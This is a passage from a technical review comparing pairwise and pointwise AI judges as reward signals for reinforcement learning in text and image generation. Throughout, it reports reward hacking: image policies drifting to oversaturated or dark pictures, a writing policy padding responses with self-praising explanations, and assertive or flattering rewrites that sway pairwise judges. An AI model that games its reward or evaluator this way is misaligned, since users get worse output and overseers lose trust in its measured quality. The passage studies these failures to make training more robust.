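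The usual remedy is to run the judge on both orders and combine the results, and accuracy depends on how they are combined. Wang, Zhang and Choi allowed Llama-3.1-8B to rate one response as better than, worse than or equal to the other. Combining its two verdicts gave 56.7% accuracy on RewardBench, while adding the probabilities from both orders and then picking the most likely answer gave 73.1%. The judge evidently tended to be more confident in the order where it was right.

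The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that order matters most when two responses are close in quality. This is a problem for training, where responses to the same prompt are often close. Averaging over both orders then leaves less information about the pairs that a pairwise judge is supposed to separate.

### How often preferences run in circles

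Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared responses from three models at a time to look for intransitive preferences, where a judge prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. They averaged each comparison over both orders of presentation. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were intransitive on 4% of prompts when the three models clearly differed in strength, and on 8% when they were similar. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, the rate was 21% to 23% in every case. Choosing at random within each pair would give a rate of 25%, because two of the eight possible outcomes are intransitive, so GPT-3.5-Turbo was not far from random.

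Order effects explain many of these cases. On more than 96% of prompts, the order of the answers changed at least one of GPT-3.5-Turbo's three verdicts. But GPT-4-Turbo produced some circular preferences even when the order changed none of its verdicts. Having the judge reason first weakened the order effect but led to more circular preferences, and allowing ties made both problems worse.

Tripathi and colleagues found similar rates on another dataset, 7.6% for Llama-3-70B and 10.8% for Llama-3-8B. *TrustJudge* reports higher rates. Among sets of four responses, 7% contained a violation for Llama-3.1-70B, 12% for GPT-4o and 32% for Llama-3.2-3B. However, a set of four contains four triples, and most violations involved ties, as when A ties with B and B with C, but A beats C. A judge with a perfectly consistent scale could produce this pattern if it failed to detect each small difference but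 detected the two combined. Adding the probabilities from both presentation orders reduced the rates to 2%, 3% and 8%.

For strong judges, genuine circles occur in only a few percent of cases, and they may not add up to a circle among policies. Xu, Ruis and colleagues compared 20 models and found no circle in the average win rates, but the choice of baseline still mattered. When they ranked the models by win rate against each model in turn, any two rankings put, on average, only 61% of the models in the same place. Many of these differences may have been small, and the theory of fixed baselines predicts some disagreement even without circles.

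People are not a perfectly consistent standard either. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) applied tests of order and transitivity to human annotators and found substantial instability in both their judgments and those of leading models. Models judged more consistently when they wrote their own grading criteria first.

### Both formats trained on the same data

In most comparisons of the two formats, the judges also differ in size or training. Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *J1*, avoided this by training both kinds of judge from the same Llama models on the same 22,000 pairs of responses. They built 17,000 of the pairs from real user requests, using a model's answer to a distorted version of each request as the worse response. The other 5,000 paired right and wrong solutions to mathematics problems. The pairwise judge earned a reward for picking the better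 response. The pointwise judge scored each response separately from 0 to 10 and earned a reward if the better one got the higher score.

The table includes results on PPE Correctness, a set of 12,700 pairs of responses to tasks with checkable answers. All figures in the table are percentages. The last two columns are calculated from the published ones. They give half credit for a tie between scores and for a comparison that is right in only one order, so that uninformative verdicts are treated alike.

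| Judge and data | Pairwise: right in both orders | Pairwise: verdict reverses | Pointwise: right | Pointwise: tie | Pairwise with half credit | Pointwise with half credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B before training, PPE | 30.2 | 44.1 | 42.9 | 25.1 | 54.4 | 55.5 |
| 8B, PPE | 39.1 | 36.8 | 53.8 | 9.4 | 58.8 | 58.5 |
| 70B, PPE | 61.2 | 21.9 | 65.0 | 13.7 | 72.6 | 71.9 |
| 8B, JudgeBench | 42.0 | 27.7 | 57.7 | 8.0 | 57.3 | 61.7 |
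| 70B, JudgeBench | 60.0 | 20.6 | 60.0 | 16.6 | 70.8 | 68.3 |

Whitehouse and colleagues conclude that pointwise judges do better on the stricter measure, which requires a pairwise judge to be right in both orders. Pairwise judges usually look better on ordinary accuracy in a single order, because a judge that reverses its verdict when the order is swapped is still right half the time, while a tie between two pointwise scores counts as wrong. If reversals and ties both get half credit, the two formats are almost level on PPE. On JudgeBench, the smaller judge does better with scores and the larger one with comparisons, but with only 350 pairs these gaps could be due to chance.

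Before training, the pointwise judge gave both responses the same score in a quarter of the PPE pairs, even though it could score to one decimal place and so had 101 possible scores.

Repeated judgments help both formats. Averaging 32 scores per response raised the 70-billion-parameter pointwise judge from 65.0% to 74.8% on PPE, though much of that gain came from breaking ties. Taking the most common of 32 verdicts raised the pairwise judge from 72.9% to 73.7%. On a separate set of 10,200 human preferences, the pairwise judge stayed slightly ahead, at 67.0% to 65.1%. But 32 judgments per response would take a lot of compute during training.

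Pairwise judges can be improved with fewer resources by rewarding them in training only when they pick the better response in both presentation orders. This cut the smaller judge's reversals on PPE from 36.8% to 28.7% and left its accuracy in a single order almost unchanged.

### Which format is easier to sway

Tripathi and colleagues also tested whether a change of style could make a losing response win. They took pairs of MT-Bench responses, recorded which one each judge preferred, and had the model o3-mini rewrite the other to sound more assertive, wordier or more flattering without changing its content. The rewritten response then won about 35% of pairwise comparisons, but got the higher absolute score in only 9% of cases. The gap was similar for all three styles and all four judges.

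A harder test made responses that broke one or more formatting rules sound more assertive. Pairwise judges became much worse at choosing the response that followed the rules, especially when the other response broke only one or two of them. Absolute scoring stayed about as accurate.

Some of the 35% may reflect real improvement. The original MT-Bench answers came from older chatbots, and a rewrite by a stronger model could make them clearer even if it added no facts. But that doesn't explain the difference between the formats, since both kinds of judge saw the same rewrites.

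These results contradict the common view that comparison is the more reliable format. *IRPM* (Song, Xie and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the case for that view, which is that pairwise judges can detect fine differences and have done well on many benchmarks. In its table, the pairwise judge J1-Qwen-32B averages 81.8% across four benchmarks, while Qwen3-32B scoring responses one at a time averages 73.8%. But only the pairwise judge was trained specifically to judge. Wang, Zhang and Choi tested the same models in both formats. On RewardBench, GPT-4o did better with comparisons (90.5%) than with scores (88.0%), while Llama-3.1-8B did worse with comparisons (74.2%) than with scores (79.3%). They suggest that comparing two texts at once requires a more capable judge.

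Both views can be right if comparison makes a judge more sensitive to small differences of every kind. Suppose a judge's unrounded score for a response is 7.6, and a confident tone raises it to 7.9. Rounded to whole numbers, both versions score 8, but the confident one wins a direct comparison. If a better explanation had added the 0.3 instead, the scores would still tie, and the comparison would pick the better response. Pairwise judging therefore works better when close responses differ mainly in substance, and pointwise judging works better when they differ mainly in style.

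Rounding could also account for much of the 9% figure. With whole-number scores, a response that starts one point behind must gain two points to win, whereas in a comparison the judge only has to find it slightly better. Tripathi and colleagues computed probability-weighted scores, but the very high tie rates suggest that they rounded them. Unrounded expected scores, the usual fix for ties, would register the extra 0.3 for tone and so may remove some of the protection that absolute scores seem to offer.

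Presentation also affects absolute scores. In the travel-plan experiment, Zheng, Yang and colleagues tested three judges and found that rewording good and middling plans for groups of eight produced 2.6 times as much score variance as repeating the identical text. Changing where a plan presented its evidence, or the order in which it discussed the travellers, had more effect for large groups than for small ones, but changing simple formatting did not. With Gemini-3-Flash, scoring against fixed criteria roughly halved the variance for these plans, from 1.57 to 0.82. A checklist of yes-or-no questions raised it to 2.22, so splitting a score into parts doesn't always make it steadier.

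### Stored responses and a policy that searches

A test on stored responses measures how often a judge errs on responses that someone else chose, whereas a policy in training samples many responses and reinforces whichever ones fool the judge. A large difference between formats on stored data can therefore shrink in training. Suppose that each response in a group of eight has an independent chance of fooling the judge, 9% with absolute scores and 35% with comparisons. At least one response would then fool the judge in 53% of groups with scores and 97% with comparisons, so a nearly fourfold difference would shrink to less than twofold.

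Consistency tests also miss some of the most exploitable errors. A steady preference for longer responses, for example, does not make a judge reverse its verdicts or rank responses in a circle.

Training on stored responses avoids most of this problem, so it is only a partial test of a reward. Wang, Song and colleagues used their judge to choose better and worse responses written by other models, then trained Llama-3.1-8B on the resulting pairs. The policy trained using expected scores on a 100-point scale won 24.2% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, against 20.9% for the one trained using whole-number scores on a five-point scale. Correcting for response length reduced the gain from 3.2 points to 1.4. The judge never scored the policy's own responses during training, so the policy could not discover what the judge would overrate.

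The judge with the higher benchmark accuracy may also be less useful in training. Song and colleagues built a pointwise judge that scored slightly below the leading pairwise judges on benchmarks overall, but using it as a reward produced better policies than using pairwise judges.

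## Experiments: scores against comparisons in image generation

Image generators are useful for comparing the two formats in training, because people can often see when a policy has learned to exploit its judge. A text-to-image model starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a picture remains. Flow-GRPO, a 2025 adaptation of GRPO, adds fresh randomness to these steps, so one prompt yields a group of different images. The judge assesses the finished images, and the update makes the steps that produced the ones it judged better more likely.

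### The Pref-GRPO experiment

*Pref-GRPO* compares the formats on the image generator FLUX.1-dev. The researchers trained several copies on the same 5,000 prompts, with eight images per prompt. Some copies received pointwise scores as rewards, either from HPSv2, a scorer trained on human preferences, or from UnifiedReward, a multimodal language model trained to rate images. One copy received the sum of the HPSv2 and CLIP scores; CLIP measures how well an image matches a text. For the last copy, a pairwise judge compared the images for each prompt, and each image's reward was its win rate.

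The pointwise rewards led to visible reward hacking. Under HPSv2, the score kept rising while the images became badly oversaturated, and their quality began to collapse at around step 160. Under UnifiedReward, the images became unnaturally dark as their scores rose. Adding CLIP to HPSv2 reduced the problem but did not remove it. The copy trained on win rates kept FLUX.1-dev's original look.

The main test was UniGenBench, a set of 600 prompts that the same researchers built. Gemini 2.5 Pro checks each image against one to five stated requirements, such as the number of objects or the wording on a sign. In a sample of 400 checks, it agreed with the majority of five human annotators 83% of the time. GenEval is an older test of whether images show the right objects in the right colours and positions.

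| Training reward | UniGenBench | GenEval | UnifiedReward score | PickScore | ImageReward | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 61.30 | 62.92 | 3.04 | 22.42 | 1.27 | 6.13 |
| HPSv2 | 58.77 | 59.31 | 3.09 | 22.62 | 1.34 | 6.20 |
| HPSv2 and CLIP | 61.81 | 64.85 | 3.08 | 22.61 | 1.30 | 6.25 |
| UnifiedReward | 63.62 | 67.28 | 3.14 | 22.88 | 1.38 | 6.31 |
| Pairwise win rate | 69.46 | 70.53 | 3.26 | 23.02 | 1.44 | 6.52 |

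Using HPSv2 as the reward made the model worse at following prompts. For example, the model's score for matching the requested style fell from 83.9 to 75.2. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that each of the usual scorers captures only part of what makes a good image, so a model can improve on one scorer while getting worse in other ways.

The last three columns are independent measures of image quality, since none served as a training reward. The pairwise copy did best on all three. But the oversaturated HPSv2 copy also scored above the base model on all three, so these measures evidently don't reflect the damage that people can see. The evidence that win rates reduced reward hacking therefore comes mainly from the pictures.

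Surprisingly, the copy trained on comparisons reached a higher UnifiedReward score (3.26) than the copy trained to maximize that score (3.14). On these test prompts, the dark style was not a particularly good way to raise the score.

### Small gaps and large updates

*Pref-GRPO* attributes the reward hacking to "illusory advantage", its term for GRPO's magnification of tiny score gaps. Pointwise scorers give similar images nearly equal scores, and magnifying the differences leads the policy to optimize for the scorer's quirks. The paper argues that win rates don't need magnifying because they are already spread from 0 to 1. As evidence, it reports that HPSv2's scores varied less within groups than UnifiedReward's, and that the policy trained on HPSv2 collapsed sooner.

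GRPO normalizes win rates as well as scores, so the magnification of small differences does not by itself distinguish the two formats. If eight images score 3.01, 3.02 and so on up to 3.08, their advantages run from −1.53 to +1.53. A judge that ranked them in the same order by comparing pairs would give them the same advantages. If the scorer's order favors dark images, the pairwise ranking will favor them too.

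The formats differ only when the scores are unevenly spaced. If the top image scores 3.40 instead of 3.08, its advantage is +2.61 with scores but still +1.53 with ranks. Among the other seven images, ranks exaggerate the small gaps more. The lowest and second-highest images differ in advantage by 0.50 with scores and by 2.62 with ranks. Ranks therefore limit the influence of one extreme image, which may help if its high score comes from exploiting a flaw in the judge, but they do not stop the policy from learning from trivial differences.

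The argument also depends on how the software normalizes scores. The formula in *Pref-GRPO* divides by each group's own standard deviation, but according to *CANDOR* (2026), Flow-GRPO's implementation divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch. Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 0.1 within groups, and the groups' averages have a standard deviation of 0.3. The batch's standard deviation is then about 0.32, and a typical advantage is about 0.3. Win rates average one half in every group, so all their variation lies within groups and a typical advantage is 1. If the baseline runs used this setting, switching to win rates would have made the updates larger, which is the opposite of what the explanation requires.

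*Pref-GRPO* also argues that training a policy to maximize scores reinforces any change that raises them, even if the increase comes from the scorer's bias, and that shrinking the advantages would only slow this down. This is true, but training on win rates likewise reinforces any change that moves an image up the ranking.

Other researchers trace the artifacts to the training algorithm. GRPO normally stops reinforcing an image within an update once the ratio of its new probability to its old one exceeds a set limit. *GRPO-Guard* (2025) finds that this ratio is systematically shifted in image generators, so the limit often fails for well-rewarded images and the policy over-optimizes. *NormGuard* (2026) finds that reinforcement learning enlarges the changes the model makes at each denoising step, which adds excess brightness and colour to the picture. This fits the oversaturated images more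 obviously than the dark ones. Neither problem is specific to pointwise scores, so they may explain why image generators are prone to such artifacts, but not why win rates reduced them.

### Ranks or a different judge

*Pref-GRPO* includes a control that tests whether the gain came from replacing the sizes of scores with ranks. UnifiedReward scored each image as before, then a program compared the scores pair by pair, and the resulting win rates served as rewards. The judge still scored one image at a time, and the only information lost was how far apart the scores were.

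This change substantially reduced the dark drift, so ranks do seem to have made training more stable, possibly because they limit the influence of extreme scores. If the software normalized across the batch, ranks may also have helped by giving every prompt the same weight, whereas scores give the most weight to the prompts with the widest spread.

Ranks had a much smaller effect on the benchmarks. UniGenBench rose from 63.62 to 64.32, or 0.70 of the 5.84 points separating the UnifiedReward copy from the pairwise one. On GenEval, ranks accounted for 0.85 of 3.25 points. The tables don't report variation between training runs, so these gains are uncertain. *Pref-GRPO* calls the relative objective "the key stabilizing factor", which is a fair description of its effect on the dark drift, but most of the improvement in following prompts came with the change of judge.

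That change also involved a different judge. UnifiedReward scored images directly, while the pairwise judge, UnifiedReward-Think, is a separate model that reasons in writing before it chooses. The pairwise copy's largest gains over the UnifiedReward copy were in rendering text (47 against 34) and in prompts that require logical reasoning (44 against 32). Checking an image step by step might help a judge on both tasks. A pointwise judge that reasoned in the same way might have produced some of the same gains, but the experiment did not include one.

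The researchers also reversed each pairwise verdict with 10% probability. The UniGenBench score fell only from 69.46 to 67.92, still well above every pointwise result. This agrees with the theory that random errors weaken training without changing its direction, though a judge's real errors are seldom this random.

### One judge, several formats

In *One Worse Image Flips the Winner*, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) removed the confound by using the same judge, Qwen3-VL-8B, for every format. They trained the generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on groups of eight images for 200 steps and repeated each experiment with 16 random seeds. For pointwise judging, they computed each image's expected score on a scale from 1 to 10 and ranked the images within each group, so small gaps and extreme scores could not affect the result.

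The main measure of success was HPSv2.1, a later version of HPSv2. The win rate in the table is the share of 1,200 prompts on which HPSv2.1 scored the trained model's image above the base model's. The correlation measures how closely each format's ranking of a group of images agreed with HPSv2.1's before any training. The base model scored 67.0 on GenEval.

| Format | Judge calls per group | Rank correlation with HPSv2.1 | Win rate after training | GenEval |
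|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each image alone, ranked by expected score | 8 | 0.33 | 56.2% | 68.0 |
| All eight images together | 1 | 0.36 | 55.0% | 68.1 |
| Pairs, one order | 28 | 0.41 | 62.6% | 68.3 |
| Pairs, both orders, counting votes | 56 | 0.48 | 63.2% | 68.6 |
| Pairs, both orders, adding log-odds | 56 | 0.51 | 66.4% | 69.1 |

Even with one presentation order, comparisons beat ranked scores by 6.4 points, about three times the between-run standard error. Both formats used ranks, so ranking cannot explain the gap. The correlations suggest that comparisons did better because the judge ordered similar images more accurately when it saw them side by side. In this experiment, direct comparison added information that even unrounded scores lacked.

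In the one-order format, the judge chose the image shown first 62.5% of the time, and the software always showed the lower-numbered image first. The first image in a group therefore earned an average reward of 0.625 and the last only 0.376, whatever they looked like. The best format asks about each pair in both orders and adds up the judge's log-odds, a measure of how strongly it favours an image. This cancels a constant preference for the first position and, unlike counting votes, still ranks one image above the other when the judge picks a different image in each order.

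Comparing images did not help when the judge saw all eight at once. Shuffling the images changed its top choice in 62.5% of groups. Replacing one clearly inferior image with another inferior one could also change which of the remaining seven it preferred. Pairwise comparisons avoid this problem because the judge never sees a third image.

HPSv2.1 is an imperfect measure, given its predecessor's effect on FLUX.1-dev. However, Chang and colleagues found no sign of oversaturation when they extended training with the best format to 600 steps, and human raters preferred the resulting model's images to the base model's in 62% of judgments. They did not ask people to compare these images with those from the model trained on pointwise scores. The extra judging nearly doubled the time per step, from 44 seconds with the single-call format to 81 seconds.

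Chang and colleagues also nearly repeated the original comparison. They trained the same generator with UnifiedReward's scores and with the pairwise reward released with *Pref-GRPO*, using eight seeds for each. The win rates were 57.4% and 58.5%, a difference well within chance, and the GenEval scores were 68.7 and 68.5. They did not reproduce the large lead reported in *Pref-GRPO*. But these runs were short, and their KL penalty was ten times as large as in Flow-GRPO's public settings, which may have limited both learning and reward hacking.

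Comparisons also worked better in a smaller study of generated driving videos. In *ReinDriveGen*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained a pointwise and a pairwise judge on the same image encoder to tell well-rendered vehicles from distorted ones. The pairwise judge was right on 95% of test pairs and the pointwise judge on 91%. Using the pointwise judge as the reward led to smaller visible improvements than using the pairwise judge, and to occasional artifacts, though the researchers compared these results only by eye.

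The experiment's design put the pointwise judge at a disadvantage. Its scores had to lie between 0 and 1, and its training used the Bradley-Terry formula to convert the difference between two scores into a win probability. The largest possible difference, 1, gives only 73%, so the judge could not assign a higher probability even when the choice was obvious, and training kept pushing its scores towards 0 and 1. The pairwise reward had a further advantage because it counted a win only when the judge was more than 85% confident, so it did not have to pick a winner between nearly equal vehicles.

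### The case for scoring images alone

Bai and colleagues use pairs of images to train their judge, but not to reward the generator. The judge, called the Thinking Reward Model and built on Qwen3.5-9B, writes a checklist for the particular image, answers each item yes or no, and then gives a score from 0 to 10. Its training uses the reward described earlier, which stops growing once the two images' scores are far enough apart.

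Their first reason for rewarding generators with scores is consistency. Swapping the order of two edited images reversed the verdict of Qwen3.5-9B in 55% of cases, Qwen3-VL-8B in 44% and the much larger Qwen2.5-VL-72B in 26%. They argue that verdicts that depend on order would give the generator contradictory rewards.

Chang and colleagues' results weaken this argument. Qwen3-VL-8B had a similar rate of conflict, 45% on pairs of highly ranked images, yet its comparisons still worked better as a reward than its scores. Scoring images separately removes the order effect but doesn't make a weak judge better at telling images apart. Before training, Qwen3.5-9B gave both images the same score in 41% of pairs on one benchmark and 57% on another.

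The second reason, computation, is stronger. Bai and colleagues use groups of 24 images for text-to-image training. Scoring a group takes 24 judge calls, whereas comparing every pair would take 276, or 552 in both orders. *Pref-GRPO* measured the difference on smaller groups, with the judge running on four GPUs. Comparisons raised the judging time per step from 3 to 7 seconds for groups of eight, and from 5 to 22 seconds for groups of 16. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) adds that developers can also use absolute scores outside training, to filter images or set a minimum standard.

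Training made the judge much better at telling images apart. Ties fell from 41% to 12% on the first benchmark and from 57% to 21% on the second. With half credit for ties, accuracy rose from 54.6% to 68.4% on the first and from 53.5% to 63.9% on the second. Most of this improvement came from imitating about 48,000 annotated evaluations. The preference pairs added about one point on each benchmark.

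The scores also worked well as rewards. FLUX.1-dev's GenEval score rose from 0.66 to 0.73, and its score on TIIF, a test of instruction following, rose from 70.8 to 77.6 for short prompts and from 74.8 to 81.4 for long ones. Two other image generators improved on every benchmark, and five image editors improved on nearly all of them. Bai and colleagues did not train any generator with a pairwise reward, so these gains show that a good pointwise judge can be effective but don't show whether it beats comparisons.

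The FLUX.1-dev result still doesn't fit the illusory-advantage explanation well. Bai and colleagues turned off normalization across the batch for this run, so they presumably still divided by each group's own standard deviation, and they used no KL penalty. Tiny score gaps should do the most harm under these conditions, yet the GenEval score rose by about 7 points on a 100-point scale, close to the 7.6 points that *Pref-GRPO* reports for win rates. The two experiments differ in too many ways for a precise comparison, but the quality of the judge seems to matter at least as much as the format.

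When Bai and colleagues trained the image editor SenseNova-U1.5, the standard deviation of the rewards within a group fell by 15% over 300 steps with their judge and by 50% with EditScore-72B, a pointwise judge eight times as large. They present the wider spread as a better training signal, but the two resulting editors scored almost the same on the ImgEdit benchmark, at 4.52 and 4.51, up from 4.30 before training.

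## Experiments: comparisons with siblings and baselines in text

Reward hacking is harder to spot in text than in images, because a padded or self-praising response can look competent at first glance. Experiments on writing and general assistance therefore mostly use other models to score the results, and only occasionally use human ratings. They also compare responses against a wider range of alternatives than the image experiments do, from a single sibling to a set of stored answers.

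### One random sibling as the opponent

*Writing-Zero* describes training runs at Alibaba on mostly Chinese writing tasks. The policy is Qwen3-32B-Base, which has had no instruction training. The pairwise judge, built on the same model, writes criteria for the task, critiques both responses and scores each from 0 to 10. BRPO (bootstrapped relative policy optimization) picks one response at random from each group as the pivot. A response gets an advantage of +1 if the judge scores it above the pivot and −1 otherwise. BRPO uses these values without subtracting the group's mean or dividing by its standard deviation.

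An unusually good or bad pivot would give nearly all its siblings the same reward. BRPO therefore discards a prompt when the group's average reward is more than 0.6 away from zero. With groups of 16, it keeps only those in which 4 to 12 responses beat the pivot. If the judge ranks the responses consistently, the pivot must then rank between fifth and thirteenth, so the filter discards 44% of prompts and wastes the computation already done on them.

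For comparison, the researchers trained a second copy with ordinary GRPO and a scalar reward model. They also repeated both runs starting from an in-house model already trained to follow instructions. WritingBench is a public test scored by a critic model, and the in-house test consists of 211 user requests.

| Starting model | Training reward | WritingBench | In-house test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | None | 6.89 | 1.23 |
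| Base | Scalar score | 8.87 | 2.83 |
| Base | Comparison with a sibling | 8.29 | 3.84 |
| Instruction-trained | None | 8.56 | 3.31 |
| Instruction-trained | Scalar score | 8.77 | 3.69 |
| Instruction-trained | Comparison with a sibling | 8.68 | 3.93 |

The two tests rank the rewards differently. For the runs from the base model, the responses show that sibling comparisons worked better. The scalar run's text had become largely unreadable, although it had the highest WritingBench score in the table. Its responses averaged 1,872 in length, including 417 for appended explanations of how well the response met the request. With sibling comparisons, the averages were 1,292 and 58. The instruction-trained model averaged 125 for such explanations before any reinforcement learning, which is more than the sibling run.

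The in-house test also has limits. Its grader is another scalar reward model, trained on human preferences between earlier responses to the same 211 requests. The researchers report that its scores agree well with human judgments but give no figure. The grader gave the unreadable text a low score, which shows that a scalar model can detect this failure, at least when the policy has not been trained against that model.

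Human raters compared only the runs from the instruction-trained model. On 166 requests, they preferred the sibling run's response 28 times and the scalar run's 18 times, and rated the other 120 pairs equal. A split at least this uneven would occur by chance nearly one time in five. The evidence for a large advantage therefore comes from the base-model runs, in which the scalar reward failed badly.

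Those runs also changed several things at once. The scalar model outputs a number without reasoning, while the pairwise judge writes out its reasoning. The scalar model was trained on about 200,000 preference pairs of all kinds, and the pairwise judge on about 10,000 selected writing pairs. The algorithm changed from GRPO to BRPO with its filter. A run with a pointwise judge that writes out its reasoning, or with the pairwise judge under GRPO, would have helped separate the effects of these changes.

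### The less accurate judge trained the better writer

On stored pairs of creative texts, the pairwise judge in *Writing-Zero* picked the response people preferred 57.5% of the time, compared with 64.7% for the scalar model. On everyday writing such as messages and social media posts, the figures were 54.8% and 62.8%. The researchers stopped training the pairwise judge early because training had become very slow. They were discarding every example on which the judge's attempts were all right or all wrong, and by the end this removed more than 95% of the examples.

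AI judges are often inaccurate on creative writing. Li and colleagues, who train models to write stories, had Gemini 2.5 Pro compare more than 4,000 pairs that professional screenwriters had already judged. Gemini agreed with the screenwriters in both presentation orders on only about 1,400 pairs. Their own pairwise judge, trained on such data, reached 68% agreement.

A judge that is right 57.5% of the time can still be useful if most of its errors are random, because random errors largely cancel over many steps. The scalar model made fewer errors on stored pairs, but the long, self-praising responses suggest that its errors followed a pattern the policy could learn. This would explain why the less accurate judge trained the policy that wrote better, although the experiment didn't measure either judge's errors on the policy's own responses.

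Asking the pairwise judge twice and counting a win only if both verdicts agreed raised the in-house score from 3.84 to 3.86, which is too small a change to mean much.

### Whether the advantages average zero

GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, so the advantages in every group sum to zero. *Writing-Zero* claims that BRPO's advantages average zero without this step, because a random response is as likely to beat another random response as to lose to it.

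This overlooks the pivot. BRPO compares the pivot with every response in the group, including itself. A response cannot outscore itself, and anything other than a win counts as −1. If the judge declares no ties, the other G−1 responses average zero over many groups, and the group as a whole averages

$$\frac{(G-1)\cdot 0-1}{G}=-\frac{1}{G},$$

or about −0.06 in a group of 16. Ties lower the average further, because they also count as −1. So does requiring two verdicts to agree. If the verdicts conflict on 20% of comparisons, the average falls to −0.25.

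The filter happens to correct most of this. With a consistent ranking and no ties, the rewards in a group of 16 can sum to any even number from −16 to 14, all equally likely. The filter keeps only sums from −8 to 8, which average zero. Ties pull the average of the groups that pass the filter slightly below zero again.

A small negative average would do little harm in any case, because adding the same amount to every advantage doesn't change the expected direction of the update. The effects of making each response less likely cancel out over many samples. BRPO differs more from GRPO in that a single group's average can still be anywhere from −0.5 to +0.5. In a group with four wins, twelve responses become less likely and only four more likely, which adds noise that GRPO would remove by subtracting the group's average.

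### A separate opponent for each response

*UniCreative* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares each response with a separate opponent drawn from its siblings, instead of with a shared pivot. The judge first writes criteria suited to the request, such as atmosphere for a horror story or warmth for a greeting card, and then picks a winner. A response earns +2 for a win and −2 for a loss, and GRPO then normalizes the rewards within groups of six.

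If each response has a separate opponent from its group and the judge's ranking is consistent, every group contains some information, because the best response always wins and the worst always loses. A shared pivot guarantees less, since all the others lose if the pivot is the best response. But separate opponents can reverse the order of two responses. In a group of six, the third best beats three of its five siblings and the fourth best beats two. The fourth best has a 16% chance of drawing an opponent it beats while the third best draws one it loses to, which gives the worse response the higher reward. A shared pivot prevents such reversals if the judge is consistent.

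WritingBench scores (out of 100) rose with training for all three Qwen3 models: from 63.1 to 73.7 for the 1.7-billion-parameter model, from 71.4 to 77.4 for the 4-billion model, and from 77.1 to 82.4 for the 8-billion model. On a test of short Chinese greetings, the share of the largest model's responses rated excellent rose from 68% to 94%.

Much of this improvement may have come from other parts of the reward. Wei and colleagues subtract five points if the model plans before writing a short text or fails to plan before a long one, and up to five more if a short text is too long or a long text too short. A win is worth only four points more than a loss, so a full five-point penalty outweighs the benefit of winning. The length penalty also directly discourages padding in short texts, one of the easiest ways to exploit a judge. Their main results compare the trained models with the starting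 models and other developers' models, but not with a policy trained on scalar scores.

Testing on WritingBench weakens the evidence further. Unreadable text scored highest on it in Alibaba's experiment, and Wei and colleagues used its method of generating tasks to produce some of their training prompts.

### A stored answer as the opponent

Pairwise-RL, the framework that Xu and colleagues developed at ByteDance, uses the soft reward described earlier. For a response y and a fixed baseline y*, it averages the judge's probabilities over both presentation orders:

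$$r(y)=\tfrac12\Big[P(\text{yes}\mid y\text{ better than }y^*?)+P(\text{no}\mid y^*\text{ better than }y?)\Big].$$

If the judge gives an 80% probability of "yes" to the first question and a 60% probability of "no" to the second, the reward is 0.7.

The stored answer, called the "ground truth", is only the best of several samples from the starting model, and nobody checks whether it is correct.

The main experiment compared two PPO runs of an in-house model with 70 billion parameters, one with the pairwise reward and one with a standard scalar reward. On internal tests, the pairwise run scored 52.3 overall, against 50.9 for the scalar run. The largest gains were in language tasks (48.2 against 45.2), long texts (73.1 against 70.6) and reasoning (51.1 against 48.7). On eight public benchmarks, the pairwise run averaged about one point more. It did better on following instructions (86.7 against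 84.3) and on difficult science questions (55.1 against 52.1), but worse on one coding test (45.9 against 47.4).

These gains are modest, and a better judge could account for them. The pairwise judge was more accurate than the scalar model on data like the training data (69.5% against 65.8%) and on unfamiliar prompts (74.4% against 70.9%). A useful control, based on one of the paper's equations, would score both texts with a scalar model and use the win probability implied by the difference as the reward. This would have kept the fixed baseline and the saturating reward without changing the judge, but the published comparisons don't include it.

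Xu and colleagues also claim that their judge is robust enough for the policy to move relatively far from the starting model without reward hacking, and they give this as the reason for setting the KL penalty coefficient to only 0.001. However, they don't report how far the policy moved, how the reward compared with an independent measure of quality during training, or how response length changed. The coefficient is also not unusual, since Wei and colleagues used the same value. Even if measurements showed no hacking, the judge might be robust, or the policy might have beaten its baseline so clearly that it had little more reward to gain.

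#### Choosing and using the baseline

The quality of the baseline mattered about as much as the change of reward. In tests on a smaller model, the overall score was 39.2 with a single random sample as the baseline, 40.7 with the best of five and 41.7 with the best of 30, but fell to 41.2 with the best of 50. Against baselines this strong, a model trained with a win-or-lose reward would lose almost every comparison at first, whereas probabilities can still distinguish a narrow loss from a clear one.

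A fixed baseline creates a further difficulty for PPO, which trains a second network to predict the reward. The same response may earn 0.8 against a weak stored answer and 0.3 against a strong one, so the network cannot predict the reward accurately unless its input includes the stored answer. Xu and colleagues found that the policy averaged 41.8 across six areas when the input included the stored answer, and 39.7 when they left it out and trained the network on scores from a pointwise copy of the judge. GRPO avoids this difficulty because all the responses in a group are compared with the same stored answer.

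### Win counts against several opponents

Wang and colleagues' RRC (ranking-based reward construction) counts each response's wins against several opponents. Depending on the version, the judge compares each response with its siblings or with stored "anchor" responses from a fixed reference policy. Each win adds 0.1 to the reward, and GRPO then normalizes the total.

The main policy was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. All the judges learned from the same 40,500 human preferences, but only the pairwise judges saw the written reasons behind them. The strongest of the simpler rewards was the probability that a response beats the current policy's greedy answer, produced by always choosing the most probable next word. This reward is already pairwise, so the experiment mainly tests how to turn comparisons into rewards.

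The next table gives the results for the version of the policy that reasons before it answers, with 8-billion-parameter judges and groups of eight. For AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard v2, GPT-5 compared the policy's responses with GPT-4's. WildBench uses absolute scores, and the questions in MMLU-Redux and MATH-500 have correct answers.

| Reward | Comparisons per group | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard v2 | WildBench | MMLU-Redux | MATH-500 |
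|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 27.4 | 6.4 | 46.6 | 55.4 | 38.8 |
| Scalar score | – | 33.2 | 7.4 | 49.8 | 52.7 | 42.0 |
| Probability of beating the greedy answer | 8 | 35.8 | 7.8 | 48.3 | 51.4 | 41.2 |
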